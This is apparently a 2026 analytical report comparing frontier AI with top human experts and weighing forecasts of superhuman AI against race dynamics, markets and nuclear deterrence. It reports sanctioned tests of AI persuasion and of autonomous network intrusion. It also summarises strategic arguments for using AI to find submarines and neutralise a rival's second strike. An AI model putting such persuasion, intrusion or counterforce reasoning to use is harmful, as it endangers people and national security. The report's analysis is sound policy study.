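*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful comparison with top human performers. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

Hackenburg and colleagues made the human side as strong as they could. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back about the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

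| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

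Because an average can hide one exceptional person, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 4 points below the AI's. A less cautious calculation put three people nominally ahead of the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected from chance alone.

The AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Actual text conversations have no such limits, so the advantage is real, but the experiment gives no evidence that the AI's arguments were better per word.

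Later models haven't overturned this result, since AI already won with models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The advantage also extends from changing opinions to prompting action. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The main limitation is that these experiments used text chat, while debaters and canvassers usually speak to their audience. A text chat with a stranger is also very different from a negotiation between people who have known each other for years.

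### Computer security and programming contests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported that both models had compromised its most difficult network, without human help, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

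The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The models showed very high ability at low cost, but the test did not compare them with the best human intruders. An elite human team might do better, especially against defenders who respond.

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The human contestants were university students, so the result doesn't cover every top programmer.

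AI initially had more trouble with contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to a problem too large to solve exactly. In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's system in a ten-hour invitational final of this kind, run by the Japanese site AtCoder. Five months later, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won a shorter contest of the same kind against about 800 people. Dębiak's win is therefore weak evidence of a lasting human advantage. Unlike most professional software work, though, all these contests have precise scoring.

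### Long and loosely specified work

Many valuable projects take days or weeks, and the client often can't say exactly what a good result would look like. AI's record on such work is weaker, but much of the published evidence is about older models.

GDPval's results went out of date quickly. In 2025, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the tasks. By December, OpenAI was reporting about 71 percent for GPT-5.2. If all of those had been outright wins, the model would have been only about 155 Elo points above the typical professional, but the figure includes ties, so the gap was smaller. The models of late 2026 are several generations newer and may well do better, but a test against typical professionals can't easily show whether they match the best professionals.

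The Remote Labor Index, released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests AI on longer tasks. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as animation and architectural design, took people about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5 percent of the projects, far below an ordinary freelancer, let alone the best. This result covers only agents available in 2025.

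The research organisation METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, according to Margondai and colleagues. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Success half the time isn't enough for most jobs. If a model completes half of its eight-hour tasks, and the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work, its chance of completing a task of t hours is 0.5^(t/8). It would then complete 80 percent of tasks that take about two and a half hours, but 99 percent only of those that take about seven minutes. Margondai and colleagues estimate that the task length for 80 percent success is even shorter, roughly a quarter of the length for 50 percent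 success. But people make mistakes on long tasks too, and METR's measure does not compare the quality of a model's work with that of the best expert.

In science, AI does much better when someone else has planned the work. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 60 research projects in 11 fields, with different amounts of guidance on each. With full instructions, the 18 combinations of model and software averaged 50.9 out of 100. With only the name of the method, they averaged 29.1, and when they had to choose the method themselves, 26.6. Most of the drop came from removing the step-by-step procedure, so turning a method into a working plan was harder for the agents than choosing the method.

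The best score without a suggested method was 51.6, from GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting. The same model scored 40.9 with less computing effort, so its limit depended on how much computing it used. The published results don't include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. There is no comparable score from human scientists, so we can't tell whether the model was above or below the best of them.

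The professional tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026), from a research team at ByteDance, raise the same difficulty, because even an excellent lawyer might not get full marks. The best model earned 66 percent on 1,346 tasks from fields such as finance, law and medicine. GPT-5.4 scored 85 percent in finance but 43 percent in science and engineering. The team selected tasks that the models of the time found hard, which lowers the scores, and newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in the test.

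One explanation for this pattern is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check its work. Williams suggests that skill at proving the hardest theorems might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same model could struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test. He finds even that alarming, because it includes making better AI. The persuasion results suggest that AI's lead extends beyond mathematics and code, though each conversation was short and its outcome easy to measure.

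### Robots and unknown facts

Physical work is the clearest case where AI remains worse than people. Robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. An ordinary adult can do nearly all of them. Robots may have improved since then, but they would need to improve a great deal to match a typical person, let alone the best.

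Models also differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. If it got 60 of 100 questions right, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer 16. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

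So strong models don't have to guess frequently, although a model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer whenever it is slightly unsure. Margondai and colleagues argue that human experts usually know the limits of their competence much better than models do, but much of their evidence comes from older models. The firm's figures don't include people, so they can't show how the best experts would compare.

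### Results by task

The table compares AI with the best human practitioners as of December 2026. "Not measured" means the evidence above doesn't include a direct comparison with them.

| Task | AI against the best humans | Main evidence and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Go under ordinary conditions | Above | Amateurs have beaten superhuman programs by exploiting blind spots |
| Proving well-defined mathematical statements | Above | Proofs of long-open problems; an expert guided the Riemann proof |
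| Explaining proofs | Not measured | Moshkovitz's complaint about one paper suggests a weakness |
| Calculations in theoretical physics | Not measured; probably above | Chandra and colleagues: 49 of 50 correct, but no physicist took the test |
| Forecasting | Level | Cup win, and a tie with a professional team |
| Persuading strangers by text | Above | Hackenburg and colleagues: the lead vanished at human speed and length |
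| Persuasion in person, negotiation | Not measured | The experiments used text chats |
| Breaking into computer networks | Not measured | Success in every completed run, but nobody defended the network |
| Programming contests with exact answers | Above | Full marks in 2025, against university teams |
| Office tasks with clear instructions | Not measured | GDPval compares AI with typical professionals |
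| Freelance projects lasting several days | Below in 2025 | The models tested are out of date |
| Scientific projects from start to finish | Not measured | Zhou and colleagues: 51.6 out of 100, without the newest models |
| Household work by robots | Below | 12 percent success, far below an ordinary adult |
| Knowing when not to answer | Not measured | Guessing rates from 4 to 59 percent across leading models |

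## How fast AI crosses the human range, and what forecasters expect

Before a machine surpasses the best humans at a task, it usually performs at a beginner's level and then at a professional's. Rivals and regulators can react during this period, which lasted decades in board games. It may have lasted only a year or two in some recent tests, though those are harder to interpret.

### Chess, Go and photographs

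The research group AI Impacts has tracked how long computers took to go from beginner to superhuman. Chess has some of the best records because players have numerical Elo ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), computers took about 49 years. A 1957 program was rated roughly 800, a beginner's standard, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. The starting date is uncertain because the 1957 rating comes from a diagram whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find.

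Elo ratings predict results. Count a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, while the highest human rating on record was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the Elo formula, a lead of nearly 700 points means the program would score on average about 98 points in 100 games against Carlsen at his peak. The comparison is approximate because the two ratings come from separate lists.

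A beginner at chess is rated about 2,100 points below Carlsen, and programs gained an average of 43 points a year. The last part of that climb, from professional to best human, matters most for the race argument. If professional standard starts at about 2200, the remaining 680 points would have taken about 16 years at the average pace, which is plenty of warning for anyone worried about superhuman chess.

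AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go, from beginner to top player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. The early data are poor because Go programs rarely entered human tournaments. AI also took over 30 years to cross the human range in English draughts, and about 20 years to reach a high professional level in the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts (2020).

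AI crossed the human range much faster in image classification. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner level at a 19 percent error rate, the median for five untrained people. A program first beat that in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3 percent. In 2015 a Microsoft program beat the 5.1 percent error rate of the better of two trained annotators.

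Programs crossed the human range on ImageNet in three years, but that range is short. Its top is one diligent annotator, whereas thousands of people devote their lives to chess. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how well a talented and highly trained person would do. Programs also needed more than 14 years to reach the untrained standard. The test was easier than the real world, too. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that, as late as January 2024, people still outperformed the models at recognising objects in practical applications.

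### Is the human range narrow or wide?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. An average person's brain is almost the same as Einstein's, compared with the enormous difference between a mouse's brain and a chimpanzee's. People overrate the differences among themselves because they notice them. If AI took ten years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, it might get from the level of an average person to Einstein's in a day.

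The history of chess counts against this. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, pointed out that chess programs took about four decades to move through the human range, and backgammon programs about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be progressing gradually. The exceptions she knew of were mostly narrow or easy problems, such as arithmetic.

The writer Scott Alexander had found the narrow-range argument convincing and repeated it in his introduction to superintelligence. Grace's evidence changed his mind, and he looked for explanations. One possibility was that human brains evolved for other purposes, and most people can use only a little of their brainpower for chess. Driving didn't fit this explanation, because people learn it easily and self-driving cars had still stalled somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers. Another possibility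 was that machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others, so their average happens to fall within the human range. He thought this was true, but that the average fell within that range too often for this to be the whole explanation. He thought the most promising idea was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is large.

He did not find this entirely reassuring. A wide range takes longer to cross at a steady pace, but if evolution got from chimpanzees to humans quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design is right.

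Grace also gave reasons why more general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Each doubling of computing hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, so gaining 2,100 points from hardware alone would take 35 to 70 doublings. Her very rough estimate for human brains was 300 points per doubling in size, or seven doublings for the same gain. That estimate combines a weak correlation between brain size and intelligence with another writer's guess about intelligence and chess, so it shows only that a much faster crossing is conceivable.

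The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The time AI takes to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. Grace's histories are good evidence that the range was wide compared with the speed of progress in the twentieth century. If progress is now twenty times as fast, a range that took 40 years to cross would take two.

### Why a rising test score is not a crossing

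FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is the most striking recent case. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separated strong models.

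These percentages don't measure where a model falls in the human range of mathematical ability. A beginner would score zero, and so might a very good mathematician working outside their own field. A model that scores 5 percent may already be better than most mathematicians at such problems. If so, the 14-month climb to 97.6 percent began near the top of the human range or above it, and doesn't show how long AI took to cross that range.

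Percentages also exaggerate changes in the middle of the scale. Suppose each Tier 4 problem is a chess opponent, and all are equally strong. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 5 percent against them is about 510 points weaker than they are, and one who scores 97.6 percent is about 640 points stronger. The gain is about 1,150 points, a little over half the distance from a chess beginner to Carlsen. If the problems vary in difficulty, the gain is larger. A gain of this size would still be very fast progress, but most of the rise in the percentage comes in the few hundred points where the model and the problems are evenly matched.

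The same model can score much lower on a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model worked alone with a budget of $300 per problem and had to supply a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none. Since these problems were all unsolved, 3 percent on this test is arguably more impressive than 97.6 percent on the other. The test is valuable because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance and reported the failures, which AI companies often don't do when they announce solved problems.

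Tests of final answers also leave out parts of the job that help mathematicians get published, such as citing sources adequately. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade solutions to ten problems. A system called ProofCouncil, which runs GPT-6 Astra many times, got nine right for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven right for $36. But the reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and ProofCouncil got negative average marks for a third of its answers.

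Forecasting gives a cleaner measurement because people and machines answer the same questions. The bots that tied with professional forecasters in the summer of 2026 had been far behind them in spring 2025, little more than a year earlier. They were already past beginner level then, so they crossed only the upper part of the human range in that time.

### What AI researchers predicted

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when machines will outperform people at everything. Half of the questions are about tasks and use the definition of HLMI. The others are about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the years by which the combined answers put the chance of each at 50 percent.

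| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is later by about seventy years or more.

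Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that before answering, the researchers asked about occupations had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could also explain some of the gap.

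A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In the 2023 survey, some people were asked in what year HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability for particular years, and their answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. The published date combines both groups. It also depends on statistical choices, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains. Each person gives only three points, so an analyst must fit a curve to them and then decide how to pool more than a thousand curves.

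The forecasts also changed oddly between 2022 and 2023. The date for HLMI, when machines could do every task, moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. If the researchers had learned something that brought HLMI 13 years closer, it would probably have moved the dates for specific tasks by more than a year. The HLMI dates are better evidence of how uncertain AI researchers were than of when HLMI will arrive. Even in 2023, they gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027.

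In a newer survey of over 1,000 researchers, from December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the seven, on the equations that describe how fluids flow. An AI solution to another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November with an expert's guidance. The first solution came less than two years after the survey, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

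### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AI to pass the best humans much sooner than the surveyed researchers did. It became known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because they thought superhuman AI might take much longer and could hardly arrive much sooner.

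The group has since published regular updates. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so good that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

In August the group changed its method, though its dates hardly moved. It had relied on METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to track how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how long the gain takes to double, then extend the trend until it reaches the level they would expect from an automated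 coder.

The forecast then changed sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as roughly the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

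Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is consistent with taking 80 percent of the doubling on a multiplicative scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). At that pace, a year of research achieves what used to take about 20 months. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

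They then forecast the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI has automated gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. Adding an estimate that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May makes the date later, because the model usually reaches 1.7 by a faster route.

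The methods agree fairly well, but several share the same inputs. If METR's estimate is too high, or if staff overrate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. METR puts the overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80 percent of it, the speed-up from AI could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. At the low end, the group would have had little reason to be surprised. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and admit that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would overturn the conclusion. They also want AI companies to pause or slow down, which may lead some readers to discount the forecast. But a forecast based on one company's research speed deserves more weight than a survey answer about 2047, because it at least starts from a measurement of AI in 2026.

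### How earlier forecasts did

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

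His own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025, as part of a forecasting panel, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On a programming test, he expected AI to score 23 percent by the end of 2026, but it reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

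Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a steadily improving model with low scores can be close to a rapid climb.

These results justify moving AI forecasts earlier, but they are weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. Many of the misses have the same cause, since anyone who expected the old trend to return would have underestimated progress on every test. Most of the questions concerned test scores and revenue, which AI companies work hard to raise. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted little effect on GDP and employment by now. *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts, was slightly too fast. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent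 as quickly as in its scenario, by the AI Futures Project's own count.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend the main alternative to *AI 2027* in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt even good technology. So far, AI's economic effects have fit their view, while its capabilities have fit the AI Futures Project's. A government that fears a rival's AI may react to the capabilities long before the economic effects appear.

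### What a short crossing does to competition

The faster AI improves, the bigger the performance advantage a developer gets from a lead of a few months. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year, so a developer six months ahead of a rival had an advantage of about 21 points and an expected score of 0.53 per game, barely better than even. If programs had crossed the same range in two years, a six-month lead would have meant an advantage of about 525 points and an expected score of 0.95, giving the rival much more reason to worry.

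Governments also have less time to prepare when AI improves quickly. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. That would have been quick enough for AI that improved as slowly as chess programs did, but far too slow for AI that went from trailing professional forecasters to matching them in about a year. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. Almost all of them thought that governments were failing to keep pace with AI, though they disagreed about most other things. Slowing AI development would give governments more time, and many AI researchers support it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development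 of the most advanced AI.

Forecasts can affect competition before AI surpasses the best humans. A government that expects this to happen in 2047 can wait and see what its rivals do, but one that believes the November 2026 forecast has about a year. It has to decide whether to speed up or seek an agreement before it can find out whether the forecast was right.

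## What a lead is worth and how long it lasts

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. An advantage need not have both qualities. A developer may earn billions from a model but lose its customers within a year, and a state may stay slightly ahead for decades without dominating anyone.

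### What customers pay for

Suppose an engineering firm pays a top specialist $10,000 for a piece of work, and an AI model does it better for $50 in computing. If only one developer sells such a model, it can charge almost $10,000. If a rival offers a nearly equal model for $60, the first developer can charge only $60 plus whatever the difference in quality is worth to the firm. Surpassing the best human creates the value, but the developer's share depends on its lead over other developers, and the customer keeps the rest.

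Even that share brought in a lot of money in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic went public in November, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much must expect revenue to keep growing and a good part of it to become profit. But Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and its quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent.

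Falling prices are one reason to doubt that a lead will stay profitable. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On that trend, a rival six months behind can match the leader's original score for about 28 percent of the original cost. A developer therefore can't profit from a finished model for long and has to keep producing better ones.

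Customers can also switch easily. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, see few network effects in AI, meaning that a model, unlike a telephone, doesn't become much more useful to one customer because others use it too. They cite a senior Google engineer's memo titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", and an argument by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein that AI is not a natural monopoly. Many users also care less about intelligence than about cost, speed and reliability. This gives Chinese developers an opening, because a shortage of computing power has forced them to be efficient. Arbel and Tokson concede strong arguments on both sides.

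Anthropic's growth doesn't prove that its lead will last, because in a market expanding this quickly, a company can multiply its revenue by twelve without securing its position. A better test would be how many customers stay after a competitor releases a better model. Some customers, such as chip designers for whom a single missed flaw costs millions, will always need the best model and may pay much more for a slightly better one. For routine work, the second-best model is often good enough.

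China's developers and officials may have different goals from their American counterparts. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes them as more concerned with making models efficient, getting businesses to adopt them and putting AI into physical products. If most of the profit comes from those areas, the country with the best model could still earn less from AI than its rival.

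### Military uses short of dominance

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. For example, clockmakers developed the marine chronometer for merchant shipping, but it also let naval captains work out their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten nations that had been safe from them. AI could likewise strengthen a military mainly through better research, intelligence and planning.

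A lead in AI could be used soonest in cyber operations, since AI can already break into hardened test networks cheaply. A state with much better AI might read a rival's secrets or disable the systems its generals use to give orders. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, thinks that a state able to remove every intruder from its own networks while crippling its enemy's could gain a great deal on the battlefield, at least briefly. But if both sides can break into each other's networks, neither can be sure that its own equipment will work, and both may hesitate to start complicated operations.

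The war in Ukraine gives some idea of what AI adds to intelligence and to autonomous forces. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukrainian forces use AI to identify targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video and hacked security cameras, and that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. A weapon without a crew can be small, cheap and disposable. Ferguson also argues that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, so the side with better AI would coordinate its forces better. He is writing an opinion piece and has a low view of Western defence ministries, but the gap in drone production he reports is striking. Ukraine expects to build ten million drones in 2026, while an American plan from December 2025 aimed for 3 percent of that number, or 300,000, by 2027.

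The country with the best models could lose a drone war because it has too few factories. Ferguson lists manufacturing capacity and battlefield data alongside AI as sources of military power. He gives perhaps the greatest weight to a government's ability to override the industries and military branches that prefer the old weapons. China is strong in manufacturing but has little combat data, having last fought a war in 1979. Fearon adds that better surveillance and targeting probably favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground. If he is right, a lead in autonomous forces would be more useful for holding territory than for taking it.

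Slow adoption further reduces the value of a lead. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet by early 2026 this capacity had not changed the basis of national power, either because the models weren't good enough or because nobody had worked out how to use them at that scale.

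The largest claims for the value of a lead concern weapons research. In an example from Pruet and colleagues, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the field has made about a century of progress at the old rate. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would start its first patrol against technology fifty years more advanced than its designers had expected it to face at the end of its service. This matters because submarines carry the nuclear weapons that are hardest to find.

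### The case for a decisive advantage

Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each has a secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani defined in an 80,000 Hours interview as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Even an enormous lead in conventional forces isn't decisive against a rival with that ability, because the rival can respond to an invasion by destroying cities. A leader who wants to dominate another nuclear power would therefore need AI that can take away that country's second strike. An article in Lawfare concludes that nuclear deterrence, not AGI itself, is the most important element of the AGI race.

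*Situational Awareness* puts superintelligence in a different class from stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, which are each a single advance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses an alternative history to explain why. If the United States had finished developing an intercontinental missile by the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union had only bombers and no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, weapons improved slowly enough for each side to protect its forces in time. A state that used self-improving AI to automate military research might jump years or decades ahead, leaving its rivals without enough time to protect their forces.

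Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) gives the most concrete account of how this could happen. The attacker must strike before the enemy can launch on warning. It must find and destroy the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its fixed silos, and shoot down any missiles that survive. Its leaders must also be willing to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks all of this is physically possible and that the expense has prevented it so far.

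Pimpale writes that radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and that satellites with lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors stationed in orbit could stop the surviving missiles. Very accurate warheads could be small enough to kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he thinks would weaken the taboo on using them.

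Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a weapon that the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. If interceptors fell to $100,000 while the lagging state still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would spend only a tenth as much as the attacker.

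But a tenfold cut brings a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only breaks even, and Pimpale's example needs a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious given his evidence from two rocket companies. Research and administration make up about 49 percent of spending at one and 70 percent at the other, so if AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale notes that the remaining costs include a lot of desk work and expensive components, such as a $100,000 navigation camera with parts worth a few thousand dollars. However, research is mostly a fixed cost, so it adds least to the unit price when a state buys tens of thousands of units, as it would with these interceptors.

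A state with a much larger economy than its rival could accept a poor exchange ratio, so the economic value of a lead also matters to the nuclear question.

### Why a nuclear rival is hard to disarm

An attacker has to destroy almost every weapon at once. If the rival has 300 and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. To be 95 percent sure of destroying all 300, the attacker would need about a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each. Missile defence would relax this requirement, but a single weapon that got through could still destroy one of the attacker's cities.

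Fearon's main objection is that no AI could reliably estimate such probabilities, because the attack would consist of thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it. This objection is strong, but it applies to some parts of Pimpale's plan more than others. A navy can test whether it knows where the enemy's submarines are by following them for years in peacetime, but it has no way to test whether it could sink them all within the same few minutes.

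The defender can also respond cheaply by adding decoys or making its missiles change course at random, which no intelligence can predict without the random numbers. Fearon notes that missile submarines could patrol large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, beyond the reach of enemy navies. A desperate state might even hide nuclear devices inside its enemy's territory before any war. He accepts that such measures are dangerous in themselves, so a lead that failed to disarm anyone could still leave everyone less safe.

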